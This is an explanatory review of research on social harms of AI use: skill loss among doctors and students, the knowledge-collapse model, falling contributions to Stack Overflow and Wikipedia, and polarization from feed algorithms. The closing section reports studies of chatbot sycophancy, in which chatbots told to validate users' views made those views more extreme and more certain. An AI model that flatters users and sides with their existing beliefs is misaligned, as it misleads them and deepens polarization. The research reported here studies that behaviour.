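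"No significant change" is also consistent with a fairly large loss. For experienced doctors, the lower end of the confidence interval is an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23.1%, or 5 points. For inexperienced doctors, the lower end also corresponds to a loss of about 5 points.

The two results are therefore closer than they first appear. An odds ratio of 0.8, which would lower a detection rate of 28.4% to about 24%, lies inside both the Polish interval and the interval for experienced Norwegian doctors. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results could also be reconciled if the effect is temporary. Doctors might look less carefully while AI is part of their routine and recover once it is removed. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient whether the cause is inattention or lost skill, but a hospital could probably fix inattention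 faster.

Settling the question would take a much larger study. Researchers would need about 8,000 unassisted procedures before AI and 8,000 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 26%, and more if they accounted for differences between doctors.

### Experiments on learning

Most of the other experiments involve people who are still learning. Researchers often report the results in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out the scores are. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of a typical class to about the 58th percentile.

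*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarizes the best-known trial, which Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Students with ordinary access to GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of solutions. They did 127% better in practice, and their exam scores showed no detectable loss. Both groups used the same underlying model, so the difference came from the instructions and restrictions around it.

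Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 software developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), those with AI scored 0.74 standard deviations lower on a later unaided quiz than those without it, and did not finish significantly faster. Developers who handed the work to the AI scored lowest, but they chose to work that way and might have learned less anyway.

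*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three short online experiments with 1,222 adults. Participants practiced with or without GPT-5, then answered three questions alone. In the first experiment, on fractions, the AI group solved 57% of the final problems and the control group 74%. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and AI users could avoid exclusion by copying GPT-5's answers. The researchers kept 185 of 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of 163 in the control group, so those left in the control group were probably better at fractions to begin with.

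The second experiment fixed this by screening everyone before introducing the AI, and the gap shrank to 6 percentage points (71% against 77%). In the third, on reading comprehension, it was 13 points (76% against 89%). The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts an hour. Participants also faced no penalty for wrong or skipped answers, so some of the gap may reflect annoyance at losing the tool.

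By contrast, Contractor and Reyes found that students scored higher after studying with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), they gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and let about half of them use AI. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, the AI group scored 7.2 points higher, or 0.28 standard deviations. A week later the gain was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, and the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.068). The AI group also broke the rules of the first test more often. Excluding rule-breakers lowers the immediate gain to between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how rule-breaking is defined.

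Part of the disagreement comes from how people used the AI. At Middlebury, 61% of the AI users mainly worked with the chatbot, for instance by asking for explanations, and only 9% mainly had it do the work. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they mainly used it to get answers. Those people solved 65% of the final problems, while people who asked for hints solved 76%.

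Study time also matters. Contractor and Reyes fixed the time available, so their students could not use AI to finish early, as students at home can. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Fan examines millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform and reports that, after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the problems that AI could easily solve. They scored lower on supervised tests of what they remembered and higher on unsupervised ones.

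The average result across experiments is a gain. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other studies and found a mean improvement of 0.19 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many of those studies tested specially designed tutors, which may teach better than an ordinary chatbot. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), AI tools that instructors designed for their own courses raised scores on AI-proof exams by 0.32 standard deviations. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports a trial with 153 students in which early access to an AI support system raised homework scores by 2.56 points but made no significant difference on an exam without AI.

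The longest study, by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. Trattner reports that it found higher homework scores after students adopted AI, but lower scores on closed-book exams and, in the longer run, on entrance exams. Students adopted AI at different times, and adoption was not randomly assigned. The estimate is right only if adopters would otherwise have kept pace with students who had not yet adopted AI. A student who turned to AI because schoolwork was getting harder might have fallen behind anyway.

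A tax on tokens would fit this pattern poorly because it could fall more heavily on the more useful product. An AI tutor that explains a proof may use more tokens than a chatbot that gives only the answer.

### Why usage records do not settle it

Fan argues that researchers lack large-scale evidence on whether people who use AI for a task can later do it alone. AI companies hold records of millions of conversations, but these show what people ask for, not what they can do unaided afterwards. Experiments test this, but with at most about a thousand people in narrow settings. The records also come disproportionately from skilled work, where many users are applying expertise they already have. Fan calls this the stock–formation gap, because the data cover the use of society's existing stock of skills much better than the formation of new ones.

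Some learning platforms, including the mathematics platform above, are exceptions because they have built-in tests. The Chinese panel, which Fan does not discuss, also combines data on many students with their exam results, though without random assignment. But for general-purpose chatbots, Fan found no large study that links a person's conversations to that person's later unassisted performance.

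She proposes building that link. Students would agree to share their chat records and take supervised tests without AI, soon afterwards and again later, including kinds of problems they had not practiced. Some students, chosen at random, would get answers from the AI, while others would get hints or feedback on their own attempts. This design would still work when every student uses AI, because it compares different kinds of assistance.

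Fan expects effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, smaller than in most of the experiments, and so concludes that the study would need thousands of students. A common rule of thumb is that a study needs about 16/d² people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. That is 100 people per group for an effect of 0.4, but 1,600 for an effect of 0.1.

The figure for lost skills is missing mainly because nobody has yet collected the data, though doing so looks feasible. Developers, who hold the chat records, would have to work with schools, which hold the exam results. AI researchers have also shown little interest. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling.

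### Firms that stop training juniors

An employer's decision to automate can also lead to a loss of skill. Junior staff in many professions learn by doing routine work that AI can now do more cheaply. Fan cites economic models by Ide (2025) and Garicano and Rayo (2025) in which automating this work deprives juniors of that training. The firm saves money now, but others bear much of the harm from the later shortage of experts.

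Suppose a law firm would pay $40,000 more to train a junior than to have AI do the same work. Once trained, she will be worth $100,000, after her pay, to whoever employs her. If she has a 70% chance of leaving, the firm can expect only $30,000 of that and will choose the AI. Society gives up $100,000 to save $40,000. The other $70,000 of expected benefit is an externality, because it would have gone to other firms.

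The junior could solve this by accepting lower pay during training. In the example, a cut of just over $10,000 would be enough. But student debt and minimum wages limit how low pay can go, and as AI gets cheaper the cut has to get bigger. AI may be doing the senior work by the time today's juniors would have been ready for it, in which case there would be no shortage.

Fan cites early studies that found falling junior hiring at firms that adopt AI. Hiring is easy to count, but the harm is a shortage of experts that may appear ten or fifteen years later, and nobody can observe how many there would have been without AI. Having juniors work alongside AI may not be enough to make them experts. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not that of junior lawyers.

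### A bill for one hospital

Colonoscopy is probably the best place to try to put a price on deskilling, since hospitals already measure the skill. Imagine a hospital that has introduced AI but still performs 3,000 colonoscopies a year without it. Its bill for lost detection skill would look something like this:

| Entry | Best available figure | Can the hospital fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures without AI | 3,000 a year | Yes |
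| Fall in the detection rate | 6.0 points in Poland (1.6 to 10.5); no significant fall in Norway | Roughly |
| Fewer patients with a detected adenoma | 180 a year (48 to 315), on the Polish figures | Only if those figures apply |
| Share of the fall that AI caused | Unknown | No |
| Additional cancers | Unknown | No |
| Cost of each cancer | Treatment costs, plus a value for lost health and life | Partly |
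| Names of the patients harmed | Unknown | No |
| Credit for growths that doctors find with AI on | A gain of 2.9 points or a loss of 3.1, on the Polish figures | Depends on the baseline |

The hospital could measure its own figure instead of using the Polish one. But even with 3,000 procedures before AI and 3,000 after, chance alone could easily move the difference by 2.3 points in either direction. The hospital would also have to separate the effect of AI from changes in staff, patients and workload.

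Estimating how many cancers will result from missed adenomas is harder still. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, patients of doctors with higher detection rates have fewer cancers later, but no randomized trial has shown that AI detection reduces cancer or deaths. Many of the extra growths that doctors find with AI are tiny, so the hospital cannot assume that 180 missed adenomas carry the average risk of becoming cancer.

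The last line of the table could turn the total from a net harm into a net benefit. On days when the Polish doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures. That is better than the 22.4% they managed without it in the same months, but worse than the 28.4% they had achieved before it arrived. If the other changes at the centers caused the fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, then 22.4% is the right baseline and AI improved detection.

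Identifying the product is difficult in other cases, but a court or tax office could do it easily here because all four Polish centers used the same Olympus system. However, a missed adenoma leaves no record, and a patient who develops cancer years later cannot show that the doctor would have found the growth had the doctor not spent years using AI. A tax would not require that proof, but the two entries needed to calculate the average harm are blank.

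### When is a lost skill a harm?

Few people regret losing the ability to calculate square roots by hand. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) cite two reviews, one of 79 classroom studies and one of 54, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They think chatbots may be different, because a calculator leaves the reasoning to the student, but they regard this as a hypothesis with only early and weak support.

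If a skill matters only for its results, the harm depends on how often people have to work without the tool. Let G be the improvement when the tool is on, L the loss when it is off, and u the share of work that people do without it. The average change in performance is

(1 − u)G − uL

which is negative when u is greater than G/(G + L). Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by about 8 points. If AI use also lowers unassisted detection by 6 points, patients are worse off on average only when the AI is off in more than 57% of procedures.

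That threshold may be too high. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors in the earlier trials had already become worse at unassisted work, which would make the AI look better by comparison. If this explains 6 of the 8 points, the true gain is 2 points and the threshold falls to 25%.

An average can also hide the cases that matter most. Margondai and colleagues report that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next, which they need when the automation fails. People also need skill to notice a tool's mistakes while it is running. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments in which doctors reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

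Some skills are needed to learn others. Liu and colleagues make this argument about fractions, which students need for algebra even if they never calculate one by hand as adults. Losing such a skill does harm even when the tool that replaces it is reliable, though a better-designed tool might prevent this. Regular practice without the tool could also preserve the skill, but this takes time.

A hospital that relies on AI has a reason to consider most of these harms, because they fall on its own patients. It has less reason to consider the failure of a shared AI supplier, when all the nearby hospitals would simultaneously need doctors who can work without AI. Similarly, a student who stops learning a subject bears much of the loss herself, but people who would have drawn on her knowledge lose too.

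## Damage to shared knowledge

A programmer who works out why her software crashes can post the answer on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions, and other people may use it for years. If a chatbot fixes the crash for her, she has nothing to post, and the people who would have used her answer don't know that they have lost it.

Epistemic degradation is a decline in the shared sources people learn from. People may contribute less to these sources, or their contributions may become more alike. The sources may also fill with unchecked text while readers continue to trust them. Researchers have the most data and the most developed theory on the drop in contributions.

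### The knowledge-collapse model

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community whose members need two kinds of knowledge to make good decisions. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone in a field. Context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms, concerns a single case. In the model, context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, just as a doctor who knows every symptom but nothing about disease cannot treat anyone.

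The same effort produces both kinds of knowledge. A doctor who puzzles over a difficult case learns about her patient and also learns something other doctors could use. She makes all the effort herself but considers only what it does for her own patient, since her addition to medical knowledge is too small to affect her. The benefit to other doctors is an externality, so people learn too little even before AI arrives. Once AI can advise her on the individual case, she has much less reason to make the effort.

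Let X be the stock of general knowledge and Y a person's knowledge of her own case. Both are precisions, meaning one divided by the variance of the error that remains, so higher is better. Let p(X) be the chance that a judgment made with precision X is close enough to the truth to be useful. In the simplest version of the model, a person's payoff is

p(X) × p(Y) − e^α / α

where e is her effort and α determines how steeply its cost rises. Her knowledge of her own case is

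Y = s + k·e + A

where s is what she knows at the start, k is how much she learns per unit of effort, and A is the accuracy of the AI's advice. She increases her effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains her:

k · p(X) · p′(Y) = e^(α − 1)

Here p′(Y) is how much p(Y) improves with slightly more precision. It shrinks as Y grows, so better AI advice reduces effort. A larger stock of general knowledge increases effort, because knowing the details of a case is more useful to someone who understands the field.

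The stock then changes from one period to the next:

next X = 1 / (v + 1 / (X + N·e))

The community's effort adds N·e, where N is larger if more people pool what they learn. Change in the world, such as new diseases, makes old knowledge less useful and is represented by v. Each period is one generation of learners, with no specified length in years.

Knowledge collapse is a long-run state in which the stock of shared knowledge, X, is zero. Whether a community can get stuck there depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. When X is small, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it by 75%. It also cuts the reward for effort by about 29%, because the reward is then roughly proportional to the square root of X. If each 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by 3% (an elasticity of 3), effort falls by about 65%, which is still enough for the stock to recover. With an elasticity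 of 5, effort falls by about 82% and the stock shrinks further. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, and in the model the elasticity is 1/(α − 1).

Above that line, a community with plenty of knowledge can keep it, but one that falls below a tipping point loses it all. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and past a certain accuracy, the community eventually loses all its knowledge no matter how much it had at the start.

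### A numerical illustration

The paper does not estimate any of these quantities from data. The table below illustrates the long-run result for a community that starts with plenty of knowledge, using made-up values of α = 1.2 (an elasticity of 5), s = 1, k = 10, N = 100 and v = 0.25.

| AI accuracy (A) | Effort | Stock of general knowledge | General judgment right | Own case right | Both right | Welfare |
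|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.148 | 3.27 | 93% | 88% | 82% | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.067 | 2.82 | 91% | 90% | 81% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 1.36 | 76% | 92% | 70% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 95% | 0% | 0 |

Welfare here is the chance of getting both judgments right minus a penalty for effort. At an AI accuracy of 1, people make slightly worse decisions than they did without AI, but they save enough effort to be better off. At an accuracy of 2, they understand their own cases better than ever, but their general knowledge has declined so much that they are worse off than without AI. General knowledge collapses completely once accuracy passes about 2.2.

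The first people to adopt the AI don't see this harm. If the AI's accuracy jumps from 0 to 2 while the stock of general knowledge is still 3.27, the first generation's welfare rises from 0.74 to 0.85, because it inherits what earlier generations built. Its descendants' welfare eventually falls to 0.69. An evaluation in the first few years would show a large benefit.

Past some level of accuracy, further improvements in AI advice lower welfare, because advice that is already good has little room to improve and each further loss of general knowledge hurts more when little is left. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar show that this also happens when the elasticity is below 4 and no trap exists, provided people start out knowing at least a modest amount about their own cases.

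### Limiting accuracy

The proposed remedy is to make the AI's advice less accurate. A regulator would add random error to it, suppressing it completely until the stock of general knowledge recovers and then permanently capping its accuracy at the level that gives the highest welfare. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes the first phase as a temporary moratorium. In the illustration, a community's knowledge stock of 0.04 falls to zero when the AI's accuracy is 2. After one period without AI, the stock instead rises to about 0.56, well above the tipping point of about 0.05, and can then recover to 1.36 even with the AI back on. A community that still has plenty of knowledge can go straight to the cap.

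The case for a moratorium depends partly on the paper's choice to score policies by average welfare over an unlimited future. Under that measure, the losses of the generations who live through the moratorium don't affect the score. A government that cared about people alive today would want to know how long the moratorium would last, but the model can't estimate that in months or years.

A cap would also hurt people whom a court could easily identify. If a regulator ordered a medical system to give worse advice, some patients would receive the wrong treatment, while the cap would protect unknown patients decades later. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, add that no developer wants to degrade its own product, that accuracy is hard to define in a rule, and that governments would struggle to enforce a cap across borders. They think caps might be workable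 in individual professions that already regulate advice.

A less drastic remedy is to pool human knowledge better, such as through public forums and open archives. Better pooling always raises welfare in the model, but with diminishing returns. With α = 1.2, making pooling ten times more effective in an already very large community raises the AI accuracy it can tolerate before its knowledge collapses by only about 0.9. Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, also wants stronger public institutions, and wants them to reward people for checking claims as well as producing them. He argues that markets pay for private predictions but underpay for verification.

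### A harm without a defect

The AI in this model does the most damage when it works best, and it never gives bad advice by the standards of product liability, so a plaintiff would have no defect to point to. The community loses a contribution that somebody would otherwise have made, but the law doesn't generally require anyone to share what they know.

Liability could make the problem worse. Developers who have to pay for wrong answers have a reason to make their products more accurate. Greater accuracy is usually desirable and would protect today's patients, but it would also speed up the loss of general knowledge. In the model, it reduces welfare once accuracy is past the best level.

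To set a tax, the government would have to estimate how much people would have contributed without AI and what those contributions would have been worth. A subsidy for contributing would more directly address the basic problem in the model, which is that people get no reward for adding to general knowledge. But a subsidy would also be hard to measure correctly, because officials can count posts more easily than they can judge their quality, and anyone with a chatbot could produce thousands of useless posts to collect the money.

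### Objections to the model

The learners in the model all belong to one generation and respond to the same incentive. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that this leaves out the people who do the most to preserve knowledge. Older experts often teach and correct others because they care about their students or their reputation, and an AI that answers the students' questions doesn't remove those motives. Even a few such experts would keep adding to the stock of knowledge after everyone else had stopped, so it could never reach zero.

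This is a good objection to the claim of complete collapse, but a weaker one to the rest of the model. A steady inflow from experts keeps the stock of shared knowledge from disappearing, but the stock can still fall a long way as AI improves. There may also be fewer experts able to play the grandmother's part in thirty years if today's juniors learn less because AI does their work.

Kallel and El Louadi object most strongly to the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. They cite AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures any biologist can use. AI might also help people share more of what they learn, for example by turning a doctor's notes on a difficult case into a publishable report.

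The baseline assumption is plainly false in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar therefore extend the model so that AI adds a fixed amount to the stock each period. The stock then cannot collapse to zero, but more accurate personal advice still reduces it. How much this changes the result depends on the size of AI's contribution. In the illustration above, at an accuracy of 3, an AI contribution of about 0.8 per period would bring welfare back to its level without AI. That is only about a twentieth of the 14.8 per period that people contributed before AI. Other values would give a different fraction, but in this example a fairly small contribution from AI can undo a complete collapse.

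Another extension lets AI improve the pooling of human knowledge as its advice becomes more accurate. Welfare still peaks at some level of accuracy and falls beyond it, unless pooling improves very fast. With α = 1.2, each extra unit of accuracy would have to multiply the effectiveness of pooling by more than about 12.

The elasticity of effort, meaning how strongly effort responds to reward, is probably the most important unknown. The trap can exist only if a 10% fall in the reward for learning cuts effort by more than a third. Kallel and El Louadi doubt that doctors, lawyers and engineers would respond so strongly, because licensing rules, reputation and professional pride keep them learning. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar make a similar point about compulsory medical training. Effort may be far more elastic among people who answer strangers' questions online for free.

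Kallel and El Louadi suggest estimating how public contributions respond to AI by comparing them before and after different firms or regions adopt it. They also identify a prediction that could prove the model wrong. If general knowledge is eroding, AI advice should eventually get worse in the fields that use it most, because AI draws on that knowledge. But if the advice didn't get worse within a few years, that would prove little, since the erosion could take decades.

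### Counting posts, views and edits

Stack Overflow provides the most widely cited evidence that people contribute less when they have AI. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, counted questions and answers there before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Weekly posts fell from around 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after the release. They had already been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016, so this drop equalled almost three years of the earlier decline.

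*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024) separates ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow from other causes by comparing it with four other sites: Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and two mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then of little help. Relative to those sites, posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16% on average, and by about 25% by the end of April 2023. Posts about the most popular programming languages tended to fall most. ChatGPT had seen more examples of those languages, so this pattern fits the explanation that people had switched to it.

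The number of questions with an accepted answer also fell 26%, from 212,775 to 157,187, according to *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024). This before-and-after comparison includes the decline that was already under way, so it is weaker evidence of what caused the drop.

The damage from a missing post depends on how much it would have been worth to later readers. Losing 16 percent of 60,000 weekly posts means about 500,000 fewer posts a year. If each would have been worth $1, the loss is $500,000 a year, and if each would have been worth $100, it is $50 million. Many questions on the site repeat earlier ones and might be worth nothing. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the average post received about as many votes as before, which suggests that the missing posts were not just the bad ones. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) reviews later studies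 that found the remaining questions are longer and harder.

Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers could be working through the same problems in private chats or company documents. In that case, the public still loses access, but some of the knowledge survives, and an AI developer that trains on the chats may pass part of it on to its customers.

The newest evidence, from the discussion site Reddit, shows no decline. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities that give factual advice, on subjects such as law and computer repair, with 90 hobby communities of similar size. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. This increase was not statistically significant, but the result rules out a fall of more than 3.4%.

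Ibrahim and Zaki also ran the same analysis on 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could not have had an effect. Posts in six communities for casual curiosity, such as one for simple explanations, fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release, but those communities had already been shrinking by about 18% a year, relative to the hobby ones, for at least five years. Without the earlier data, a researcher might well have attributed the fall to ChatGPT.

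They argue that similar drift could account for the declines in earlier studies. Such drift is a serious problem for studies that only compare a community with itself a year earlier. It is a less convincing explanation for Stack Overflow, where the fall was abrupt and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues allowed for a separate steady trend on each site. Both results could be right. Programmers had a chatbot that answered their questions well from the start, while someone with a legal problem in early 2023 may still have wanted to ask people.

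From 2021 and 2022 to 2024 and 2025, the number of posts in Reddit's advice communities rose 24% relative to its hobby communities. Ibrahim and Zaki do not attribute the increase to ChatGPT, because Google had meanwhile signed a licensing deal with Reddit and started showing AI summaries in its search results. These changes would make it hard for a court or tax office to establish a baseline for the period when most people began using AI.

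The evidence that ChatGPT reduced activity on Wikipedia is clearer for reading than for writing. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write versions of 2,206 recent and popular articles, then separated the articles it could imitate well from the others. After ChatGPT's release, new articles that it could imitate well received about 29,000 fewer views a month than expected from the trend in the others. They also received about seven fewer edits a month, but the evidence for that was weak.

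The 29,000 is a relative figure. Views of the articles that GPT-3.5 could imitate hardly changed, while views of the others went up. The figure therefore doesn't show how many readers Wikipedia lost, or whether it lost any. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite the study as evidence that people write less on Wikipedia as well as read less, but the data on edits are too weak to support the claim about writing. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) tested whether total page views had fallen in twelve languages and found a significant fall only in Swedish. With twelve tests at the usual 5% threshold, one false positive would be unsurprising.

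### When everyone consults the same source

Shared knowledge can also deteriorate when contributions become too similar. If 100 people estimate something and each is typically off by 10, with independent errors, their average will typically be off by about 1. If all 100 copy one source that is typically off by 10, their average will typically be off by 10 as well. Each person is as accurate as before, but averaging no longer reduces the error.

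Before the economic model above, Peterson used the term "knowledge collapse" for a loss of variety. In the abstract, Peterson argues that language models tend to produce text near the center of their training data, so relying heavily on them could narrow what people know. Peterson adds that people may seek out unusual sources if they think it is worth the effort.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT produced more similar work. Kallel and El Louadi caution that the experiment was small and short. Software can measure similarity by converting each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists, as Lyu and colleagues did with Wikipedia articles. But a similarity score doesn't measure damage, because similarity is sometimes useful, as in instructions for using a fire extinguisher. When research proposals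 are similar, promising ideas may go untried. The harm from one more AI-assisted essay also depends on how many other people used the same tool, so it can't be measured from that essay alone.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model what happens when an AI system learns from people who are already learning from it. Each person starts with one piece of information and then repeatedly averages her belief with those of the people she listens to. In each period, the AI's new answer is

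ρ × its previous answer + (1 − ρ) × a weighted average of people's current beliefs

and people give that answer some weight in their own beliefs. A low ρ means that the AI updates quickly. Everyone eventually agrees, and the learning gap is the distance between what they agree on and the average of everybody's original information.

The model's population has a majority and a minority who mostly talk within their own groups, which gives the majority too much influence even without AI. An AI that updates quickly absorbs that imbalance and feeds it back before it can fade. The main result is that when the AI updates too quickly (ρ below a certain threshold), practically no choice of training weights improves learning in every situation the model covers, whereas some choices do when it updates more slowly.

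This test is demanding because the same weights must work for every pattern of AI use and for a wide range of segregation. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, that range must include societies where people are more than 40 times as likely to be connected within their group as across groups. An AI system can fail this test and still improve learning in most real societies.

A more practical result is that giving the majority too much weight in the training data can cause the AI to make learning worse at any level of segregation. This happens, for example, when the majority is twice as large as the minority, both groups rely on the AI equally, and the majority gets more than 80% of the weight instead of its fair share of 67%.

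In the model, specialized AI systems improve learning on every topic, compared with having no AI, when each one learns about a topic only from the group with first-hand information about it. Replacing them with one general system makes learning worse on at least one topic. To measure that loss outside the model, a regulator would need to know what everyone knew before they started consulting the AI. A plaintiff would struggle even more, since the AI may have reported people's beliefs faithfully.

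### Unverified text and misplaced trust

AI-generated text can also reduce the quality of the sources that later AI systems train on. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) models pairs of people who share the benefits of a joint task. Each person can do the work, leave it undone or use AI, and the quality of AI work declines as more people use AI.

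In one of the paper's examples, a task done by two humans gives each of them a benefit of 4.5 for an effort of 2, a net gain of 2.5. Using AI takes an effort of only 1.5 and at first works just as well. People switch to it until its quality has fallen enough to cancel the saved effort, which happens when half of them use it. The average net gain is then 2.25, down from 2.5 before AI existed. Each user saves effort but leaves a partner with worse work and lowers the quality of AI for everyone else.

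The result depends on how much AI quality declines with use. So far, leading models have improved while their use has grown enormously. Developers have also changed their methods, so AI-generated training data may have done some harm, but too little to outweigh the improvements. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) raises the related possibility that people learn from a degraded archive and then make worse contributions to it.

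Even the amount of online text that comes from AI is hard to measure. Ibrahim and Zaki ran 274,411 Reddit posts through software that scores how machine-like a text is. They estimate that by 2024 and 2025 the share of AI-written posts had grown by 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby ones. They found no such rise in the comments, where most of the answers are, but their software could not reliably recognize comments from two of the four AI models they tested. Their estimate also does not measure how accurate the posts are, since an AI-written answer may be correct and people can post falsehoods too.

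False statements harm even readers who never believe them. Suppose a reader uses 1,000 statements from a website. Checking one takes a minute, and acting on a false one wastes half an hour. If 2% are false, she does better to trust the site and lose 600 minutes than to spend 1,000 checking everything. If the share rises to 5%, trusting the site would waste 1,500 minutes, so she checks everything instead. She loses 400 minutes more than before, and spends 950 of her 1,000 minutes checking true statements. A reader who doesn't notice the change keeps trusting the site and loses 900 minutes more than before.

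A court could perhaps compensate a reader who was misled by a particular falsehood on a site. A reader who avoided every error has no such claim, because her loss comes from the error rate of the whole site rather than from any single false statement.

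## Political polarization

Losing shared sources of information may make political arguments harder to settle, but people can also grow apart while reading the same news. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and how warmly they feel towards the other. Polarization of opinion is the distance between people's views on issues such as immigration or taxes.

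Researchers measure affective polarization with a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives her own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gap of 47.5 among 1,983 US Democrats and Republicans. A person's gap can shrink because she warms to the other party or cools towards her own.

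A common measure of polarization in opinions is the distance between the two parties' averages. Suppose Democrats average 30 and Republicans 70 on a 100-point scale. If AI moves everyone up by 10 points, it has changed public opinion a great deal, but the distance is still 40.

AI could affect either kind of polarization by choosing which social media posts people see, agreeing with whatever they already think, or arguing for a side when someone tells it to.

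### Feeds that rank posts

Social media companies use machine learning to fill each user's feed with posts predicted to hold their attention. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta altered these feeds. In an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, one team cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that participants saw less uncivil language, but that affective polarization and seven other measures of attitudes did not measurably change. Another team showed Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but that their political attitudes did not detectably change either.

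A later experiment on X, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), targeted hostile posts directly. A browser extension rearranged the feeds of 1,256 people. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. For seven days, the extension moved flagged posts far down some participants' feeds and added more flagged posts to other participants' feeds. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

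People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers say each change is as large as three or more years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. But the intervals run from almost zero to about twice the estimate, and the final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. The experiment also tested the effect of seeing more or fewer hostile posts, not the effect of X's own ranking.

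Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 users to X's algorithmic feed or a newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the newest-first feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching it off for people who had been using it had no measurable effect on opinions. Neither switch changed affective polarization.

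Turning the algorithm on probably has a different effect from turning it off because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after it is turned off. The 2020 experiments took people off an algorithm they had used for years, so the experiments could have missed an effect that had already happened. The same problem affects *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, which reports that deactivating Facebook had almost no effect on polarization in France.

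### Chatbots that agree with their users

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and side with what they already think. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on it with 3,285 people. In one design, described in Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, people stated their views on a subject such as gun control, then talked to a chatbot told to validate those views, one told to challenge them, or one given neither instruction. Validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and challenging ones did the opposite.

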